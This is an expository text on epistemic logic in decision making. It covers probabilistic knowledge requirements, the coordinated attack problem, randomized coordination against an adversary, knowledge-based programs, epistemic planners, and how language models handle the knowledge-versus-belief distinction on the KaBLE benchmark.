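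A reckless robot reads its sensor once and then drives on whatever the reading. Its two possible credences that the door is open, weighted by the probability of each reading, average 0.6, as the reflection principle requires. Since the robot drives after either reading, the probability that the door is open when it drives is also 0.6.

The equation also requires that, given the agent's local state, φ be independent of whether the agent performs α. Suppose the agent chooses at random between α and another action, and φ is "I am not performing α". Its credence in φ is 1/2 when it chooses, yet φ is false every time it performs α. This problem cannot arise if the local state determines the action, or if φ depends only on the past and present state of the system.

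By the equation, an agent meets a requirement of 0.95 if it acts only when its credence is at least 0.95. An agent can also meet a requirement while sometimes acting on a lower credence. Suppose a hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and an agent always acts. In 1% of runs, all with the bit equal to 1, a message reveals the bit to the agent. In the other 99%, the agent's credence that the bit is 1 is 0.89/0.99, just under 0.9. The agent meets a requirement of 0.9 because the bit is 1 in 90% of runs, although its credence reaches 0.9 in only 1% of them.

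But the agent's credence can't often be far below the requirement. The agent's doubt is 1 minus its credence in φ when it acts. If φ holds with probability 0.99 when the agent acts, the equation gives an average doubt of 0.01. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds a given positive level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so the doubt exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. When the agent acts, its credence is therefore at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.9.

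In general, a requirement of 1 − ε² ensures that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent's credence in φ is at least 1 − ε. In this sense, the agent "probably approximately knows" φ. If the requirement is 0.9999, both bounds are 0.99. If it is 1, both are 1, and a credence of 1 is knowledge because every run in these systems has positive probability. This case is Moses's original principle.

Averages can hide strange decisions, as Zamir and Moses's main example shows. Alice and Bob want to fire at the same moment, but each message between them is lost with probability 0.1. If Alice has orders to fire, she sends Bob two messages. Bob replies "yes" if at least one arrives and "no" otherwise, and he fires only in the first case. Alice fires in the next round whatever she hears.

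| What Alice hears | Probability | Her credence that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

Her average credence is 0.891 + 0.099 = 0.99, and when she fires, Bob fires too with probability 0.99. But after a "no" she fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. If she doesn't fire in that case, the probability that Bob fires when she does rises to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.999. A designer who only checked the success rate against a target of 0.95 would miss this improvement, because 0.99 already meets the target.

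### Coordinated attack

Alice and Bob's task is a relaxed version of the coordinated attack problem, which requires certainty. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above the enemy in a valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or captured.

General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. General B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that, and if it had been lost, A would stay in camp. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if every messenger gets through, the generals never reach a point where both can safely attack.

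A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. Suppose some protocol guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that they don't attack if no message arrives. Among the runs in which they attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. The general who sent the last delivered message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had not. The other general would then have to attack too, so there would be an attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of run.

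Let ψ be any condition for general A's attack, such as "A has decided on dawn". B attacks only if A does, so ψ must also hold whenever B attacks, and by Moses's principle B must know ψ. "B knows ψ" is then a condition for B's attack, and therefore for A's, so A must know that B knows ψ. This step repeats forever, so the generals need common knowledge of ψ. Each delivered message adds at most one more level of knowledge about knowledge, and Halpern and Moses prove that communication cannot create common knowledge if delivery is not guaranteed.

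Actions in a fixed order are much easier to coordinate. If B may attack only after A, and A may attack only if ψ holds, then B has to know that A knew ψ. One message from A can give B this knowledge.

Halpern and Tuttle analyse how close to certainty the generals can get when each messenger has a known chance of success. General A tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, sends ten messengers, each of whom gets through with probability 1/2. A attacks if the coin landed heads, and B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. All ten fail with probability 1/1,024, so when A attacks, B also attacks with probability above 0.999.

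Suppose B also sends a messenger back to report whether any of the ten arrived. A may then learn that B has heard nothing, and if A still attacks, it does so knowing it will fight alone. If B sends no report, both generals act exactly as before and succeed just as often, but each always has a credence of at least 0.999 that they are coordinated. When B hears nothing, for instance, the coin almost certainly landed tails and A is staying in camp too. A guarantee about each general's credence when acting is therefore stronger than one about the overall success rate, although here A gets it by knowing less. A would do better to receive the report and use it, as Alice could.

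An even stronger guarantee would hold given everything that has happened so far. Once the messengers have arrived or failed, the probability of coordination is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be at least 0.99 in every case would therefore mean requiring it to be 1 in every case, and the generals would have to solve the original problem.

### Random choices against an adversary

These success rates depend on knowing how often messages get lost. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch dropped that assumption in 1996. In their version, an adversary decides which messages arrive but cannot see the processes' random choices. Each process starts with a vote of 0 or 1. If any vote is 0, every process must decide 0. If all votes are 1 and all messages arrive, every process must decide 1. In other cases either decision is acceptable, as long as the processes rarely disagree.

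The algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds, R. One process draws a secret key k at random from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Every process tracks its information level. It reaches level 1 when it has heard from all the others, directly or through another process, and level 2 when it knows that all the others have reached level 1. Higher levels work the same way. At the end, a process decides 1 if it knows that all the votes are 1 and its level is at least k. The processes' final levels differ by at most one, so they can disagree only if k equals the higher level. The adversary can control the levels but not the key, so it causes disagreement with probability at most 1/R.

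*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) proves that information levels are levels of nested knowledge. If φ describes the votes and E means "everyone knows", a process p has level n exactly when K_p E^(n−1) φ is true and K_p E^n φ is false. At level 1 it knows the votes, at level 2 it knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Common knowledge would be an infinite level, which the processes never reach. They decide using finite levels, and the random key makes it unlikely that a difference between two processes' levels affects their decisions.

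They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a probability of disagreement below 1/R, which improves on the earlier bound of 1/(R + 1). Suppose that all votes are 1. If no messages arrive, process p must decide 0, because it cannot rule out that another process voted 0. If all messages arrive, p must decide 1. A chain of intermediate cases connects these two, and either p or another process q cannot distinguish each case from the next. A process that cannot distinguish two cases has the same probability of deciding 1 in both. In any one case, the probabilities for p and q can differ by at most ε, the highest permitted probability of disagreement. Along the chain, p's probability of deciding 1 must rise from 0 to 1 in R steps of at most ε each, so ε is at least 1/R.

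Reducing disagreement to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds. Alice needed only two messages to reach 1%, because she could rely on each getting through with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The tasks differ in some details, but the contrast suggests how much a justified distribution helps. Limiting the adversary may also help. If at least one message has to get through in every round, as in a standard model of shared memory, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower bound drops to a constant times 3^(−R). They do not show that any algorithm achieves this bound.

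The analysis uses the knowledge operator K_p to describe what each process has learned about the votes. The probabilities come only from the processes' random choices, and no process needs to assign probabilities to which messages the adversary will drop.

### Were epistemic logics unused in planning?

Epistemic logic had been used in decision making more than a decade before Dix and colleagues remarked, in 1999, that it had not been used in decision making or planning. In *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, Moses and Tuttle gave a method for turning specifications of simultaneous actions into protocols. The processes act as soon as they have common knowledge of the relevant condition. They can attain common knowledge because they communicate in synchronised rounds and only a limited number of them can fail. No other correct protocol could act sooner, whatever the inputs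 and faults. Moses's later theorem explains why, since acting any sooner would mean acting without common knowledge of a necessary condition.

Researchers had also been using knowledge-based programs, whose instructions test what an agent knows. A sender's program might be "if you do not know that the packet has arrived, send it again". The designer can first check that this program is correct, then work out which observations give the sender that knowledge. On a line that loses packets, the sender has to wait for an acknowledgement, but on a line that always delivers within a second, it needs only a clock. The same knowledge-based program can therefore lead to different ordinary programs on different networks. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum write Varghese and Lynch's algorithm in this form in only a few lines.

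Some knowledge-based programs cannot be implemented, because what agents know depends on which program they are running. One example is the program "do α if you know that nobody ever does α". If no agent ever did α in any run, every agent would know this, and the program would require them to do α. If an agent did α, it could not know that nobody ever does α, so the program would not have allowed the action. No ordinary program can therefore implement this one, and a designer has to check that a knowledge-based program can be implemented.

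The remark was closer to the truth about automatic planners. In the 1980s Robert Moore published a logic of knowledge and action, in which an agent may have to find out a safe's combination before it can open the safe, but few working planners used anything like it. This has since changed. In 2002 Ronald Petrick and Fahiem Bacchus presented a planner that tracks what the agent knows instead of what is true, and Petrick and Mary Ellen Foster later used it in a robot bartender that plans when to ask customers for their orders. In 2015 Christian Muise and colleagues showed how to translate some problems about nested beliefs into ordinary planning problems, which existing planners can solve. They limit the depth of nesting and exclude beliefs of the form "A or B". Such restrictions matter in practice because epistemic planning for several agents is undecidable in general.

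For the robot at the door, such a planner could find a plan that does not rely on the sensor. The robot asks the engineer, who can see the door, and goes ahead if the answer is "open". If the engineer is reliable, the robot then knows that the door is open, so the plan satisfies even a specification that forbids collisions. The planner can find this plan without probabilities, but it needs them to judge whether asking is worthwhile. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the plan gains 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for a single free sensor reading. If the penalty is 4, the plan gains only 2 on average, and a robot that is allowed an occasional collision should use its sensor.

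### Language models

An agent built on a language model gets much of its information as text, which mixes facts with people's beliefs. Suppose the engineer writes "I believe the door is open" while a camera shows that it is shut. The agent should record both that the door is shut and that the engineer believes it is open. If the agent discards the belief as false, it will not foresee that the engineer is about to walk into the door.

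Mirac Suzgun and colleagues created the KaBLE benchmark to test whether language models can distinguish knowledge from belief. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) describes its 13,000 questions, which span 13 tasks and use both true and false statements from ten subject areas. A model that reads "I believe that p" and has to say whether the speaker believes p should answer "yes" even if p is false. From "James knows that Mary knows that p", it should infer that p is true by applying axiom T twice. The models often had trouble with such nested knowledge and did not consistently treat what somebody knows as true. Some did well at confirming statements but much worse at verifying them.

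Suzgun and colleagues published results for 24 language models in 2025. GPT-4o confirmed the speaker's own belief with 98.2% accuracy when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models were much better at recognising a third person's false belief. This suggests that they can represent false beliefs, but that something about a user's own statement leads them to answer whether the statement is true instead of whether the user believes it.

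A follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), examines this tendency to check facts when the question is about a belief. It replaces "believe" with 18 different verbs and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. It also tests a change to the model's attention during generation. If the outcome depends on the phrasing, as the title says, KaBLE's percentages do not measure a fixed ability to tell belief from knowledge. They are also an outdated guide to current systems, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

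These tests concern a model's answers to questions. A designer can leave the decision about the door to an ordinary program that keeps the belief state, treats the model's description of a camera image as a sensor reading, and applies the threshold of 5/6. If the model is right about 90% of images, whether the door is open or shut, the description "open" raises the robot's credence that the door is open from 0.6 to 0.93, which is above the threshold, so the robot goes. Asking the model about the same image ten more times should raise this credence very little, because a model that has misread an image once is likely to misread it again.
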